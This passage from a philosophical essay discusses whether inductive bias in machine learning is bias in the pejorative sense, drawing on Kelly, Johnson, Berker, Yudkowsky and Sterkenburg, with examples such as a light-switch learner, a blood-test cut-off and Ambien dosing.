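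The standard need not be one that anybody ought to follow. Kelly discusses Buridan's ass, a donkey placed halfway between two identical bales of hay. If it treated like cases alike, it would never choose, and would starve. A donkey that always went left would be biased towards the left, and would be better off for it. Johnson thinks the two accounts meet here, because the choice between two identical bales is underdetermined.

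Waters and Honenberger (2025) define a bias as any violation of a symmetry standard that is relevant in the context. In the earlier version of their paper, *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, they reject the broader definition of a bias as any deviation from a standard. By that definition, an athlete who wasn't good enough to make the team would have given a biased performance.

They divide most biases in AI into three classes, according to which symmetry fails. In an error bias, the results don't match the world. In an inequality bias, the system treats people, data points or theories unequally. In a process bias, the system departs from some ideal way of reasoning. After three labels, the staircase learner has an error bias. It also has an inequality bias, because it favours one of two possibilities that fit the labels equally well. It is less clear whether it has a process bias, because that depends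 on what an ideal reasoner with the same information would have done.

Whether a choice is biased depends heavily on what counts as information. According to *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a choice that looks arbitrary on the data alone may be "very unbiased" once we include what the learner knows about the subject. An electrician who sees the first three labels will predict that the light is on at 10. The labels don't favour her answer over "off", so her knowledge of wiring is an inductive bias by Mitchell's definition, but no critic would accuse her of prejudging the matter. If we counted her training as part of her evidence, most of the bias would disappear without any change in her reasoning.

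She might complain that the staircase learner fails to treat like cases alike. It classifies the light as on with only the top switch up and off with only the bottom switch up, though the two switches do the same job. The complaint is correct about the light, but the learner's three labels don't show that the switches do the same job. If the bottom switch were a master switch that turned the light off whenever it was up, the two settings would be relevantly different and the learner's answers would be right.

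A method supported by background knowledge can satisfy a norm about evidence and still break a moral one. Johnson adds a fourth evaluator, who hides all information about gender and judges Mary only by her standardized test scores. The evaluator may have good reason to think that the scores predict success. But Johnson argues that the evaluator's method is still a form of gender bias if women have had less access to test preparation and this explains both their lower scores and the evaluator's tendency to reject them.

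### Whether the neutral sense exists

Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that "bias" has a non-pejorative sense. He argues that Kelly needs this sense for two purposes and that it serves neither. The first is to protect the definition of bias from counterexamples. The second is to reply to scepticism about the external world. In that reply, Kelly concedes that we are biased against sceptical hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that all our experience is an illusion, but maintains that we can still know they are false.

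Kelly defends both uses in his replies. He rejects the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of "bias" is a misuse, and continues to hold that there can be "biased knowing". The first point matters more for inductive bias. If Berker is right, the assumption about overhead light and the preferences that let a learner generalize must each either break some norm or not really be a bias.

Scientists' neutral use of "bias" doesn't refute Berker. Physicists use "work" in a sense in which someone who holds a heavy box still for an hour does none on the box, and we learn little from this about the word's ordinary meaning. But nothing in the theory of learning depends on whether Berker is right about the ordinary meaning of "bias". Mitchell's argument would be just as good if he had written "assumption" throughout. The ordinary meaning would matter only for inferring that a learner deserves criticism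 because it has an inductive bias, and that inference fails on either view.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction in *Inductive Bias*. He defines statistical bias as a systematic direction in errors and inductive bias as a systematic direction in belief revisions, and admits that he doesn't know why the second is called a bias. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that cognitive biases are not like inductive biases, and that he raised the subject because the shared name had confused people.

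One reader asked Yudkowsky why we should measure inductive bias from a uniform prior instead of from the best possible one. If we measured it from the best prior, more bias would always be worse, and "bias" would again be a criticism. Yudkowsky answered that the best prior gives a probability of 1 to exactly what is going to happen. By that standard, everyone is biased unless they already know the future. The reader's proposal has the same weakness as a norm of truth, because under it we would criticize learners who have done nothing wrong.

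Yudkowsky is right that "inductive bias" and "cognitive bias" have different meanings, but one tendency can be both. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model confirmation bias as stubbornness in a learner. This stubbornness influences which generalization the learner reaches, so it is also an inductive bias by Mitchell's definition. Showing that a tendency is an inductive bias therefore doesn't rule out that it is also a cognitive bias.

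### Systematic errors that nobody calls biases

Some systematic departures from a norm don't seem to be biases. Johnson mentions someone who always mispronounces "Gödel" as "girdle", and Kelly himself discusses someone who makes the same mistake every time they do long division. If these people aren't biased, systematic error isn't sufficient for bias, and the staircase learner may not be biased either.

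Kelly answers that he is offering an explication, Carnap's term for replacing a vague everyday concept with a clearer one that serves theory better. An explication can depart from ordinary usage in marginal cases. He also observes that typical biases break a requirement to treat like cases alike. A person who always forgets to carry a digit doesn't favour one side over another, which may be why calling them "biased" sounds wrong.

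By this test, the staircase learner's error is more like a mistake in long division than like prejudice, because nobody gains or loses from its preference for one switch setting over another. The learner that could use only one cut-off for a blood test has the same kind of limitation, but its errors affect people. After training mostly on group P, it misdiagnosed only members of group Q. It is natural to call this learner biased, although its reasoning was no worse than the staircase learner's.

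We still have to choose which symmetry matters. This learner treats like cases alike in one respect, because it gives the same diagnosis to any two people with the same reading, but its error rates differ between the two groups. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* points out that, except in rare circumstances, no system can satisfy all the common measures of fairness at once. A critic therefore needs a reason to think the system ought to have preserved the symmetry it broke. In this example the reason is obvious, because patients in Q receive wrong diagnoses that a second cut-off would prevent.

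### Do inductive assumptions bring in values?

The choice between symmetries is partly a question of values. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson makes the broader claim that values are part of the operation of machine learning itself. She sets aside unjust patterns in the data and the commercial pressures on engineers, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer without selfish motives could build a value-free algorithm for use on real data about people.

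She starts from underdetermination and the assumptions needed to overcome it, which she calls "canons of inference" to avoid arguing about the connotations of "bias". Someone has to decide which canons to use. Defenders of value-free science answer with a list of epistemic values, meaning values that promote truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. These defenders accept that scientists rely on such values but want to keep social and political values out of inference.

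Following the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson replies that we can't separate epistemic values from social ones. One version of her argument is about how we justify choosing a value. If accepted theories have ignored women, preferring consistency with them helps to keep things that way, even though consistency seems purely epistemic. Preferring novel theories, as some feminist scientists do, helps to change this. Johnson argues that our reasons for either choice are partly social. An engineer who picks a simple model over a flexible one must also explain why simplicity should count, and her explanation will probably mention what the program is for.

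The other version holds that an epistemic value takes on the values of the setting in which people apply it. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The trials hadn't accounted for average differences in metabolism between them. About twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, so many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming a single dose was simpler, but in Johnson's view only because researchers treated men as the standard case.

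In *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft dated December 2025, Sterkenburg accepts that evidence underdetermines conclusions, that every learner needs assumptions to go beyond the evidence, and that values enter machine learning. But he disagrees with Johnson when she treats the learner's assumptions as epistemic values and so applies Longino's argument to them.

Sterkenburg adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton, in which a chemist examines one sample of a salt and infers that all samples of it form the same type of crystal. The observation alone doesn't support her conclusion, so she relies on a principle that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. This principle is a claim about crystals, and she uses it because she believes it is true. We can ask what evidence she has for it, but it is much less clear that we should ask which value she is promoting, as we might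 if she had appealed to simplicity. Sterkenburg therefore thinks that calling such an assumption a value may take for granted what Johnson has to prove.

Johnson could ask the chemist to justify the principle, then to justify that justification, and so on. She suggests that people must stop somewhere, and that the decision to stop is practical and so depends on values. Sterkenburg has two answers. First, if Hume was right that induction has no ultimate justification, values can't supply one either. Second, Johnson's suggestion works only if somebody has to actively decide to stop. He seems right about the second point, because a chemist can run out of reasons for her principle without adopting a political one.

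The Ambien case is harder to divide between them. "One dose suits everyone" is also a factual assumption, and we can criticize it as false without showing that simplicity contains social values. But that criticism doesn't explain why researchers failed to check the assumption, whereas Johnson's account of whom they took to be typical might. Sterkenburg separates values that cause a choice from values that serve as reasons for it, and sets the causes aside because, in a general sense, they affect all research. Here, such a cause may be what we most need to know about, because it could lead people to leave other assumptions unchecked.

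Sterkenburg concedes that some of the design choices in his own main example were made for convenience. The example is an early convolutional network that Yann LeCun and colleagues designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They chose a convolutional design because its built-in assumptions matched what they knew about recognizing shapes. But they measured error by squared differences, for instance, because the training method couldn't use a simple count of mistakes. Facts about handwriting didn't rule out every other measure.

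He leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with ethical and social values. He also admits that designing a learner is hard to separate from deciding what problem it should solve, so social concerns may well influence the design. But he objects to the idea that epistemic reasons reduce to other kinds of values. He thinks engineers can have good epistemic reasons for an inductive bias even though other considerations always play some part.

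The difference affects how we would criticize the designer of the blood test. She assumed that one cut-off would suit both groups, which is a factual claim, and the correctly labelled records show that it is false. She also told the learner to make as few mistakes as possible, counting each mistake equally. Because most of the records came from P, this put all the errors on Q. No record could show that instruction to be false, because it expresses a decision about whose errors matter and how much.
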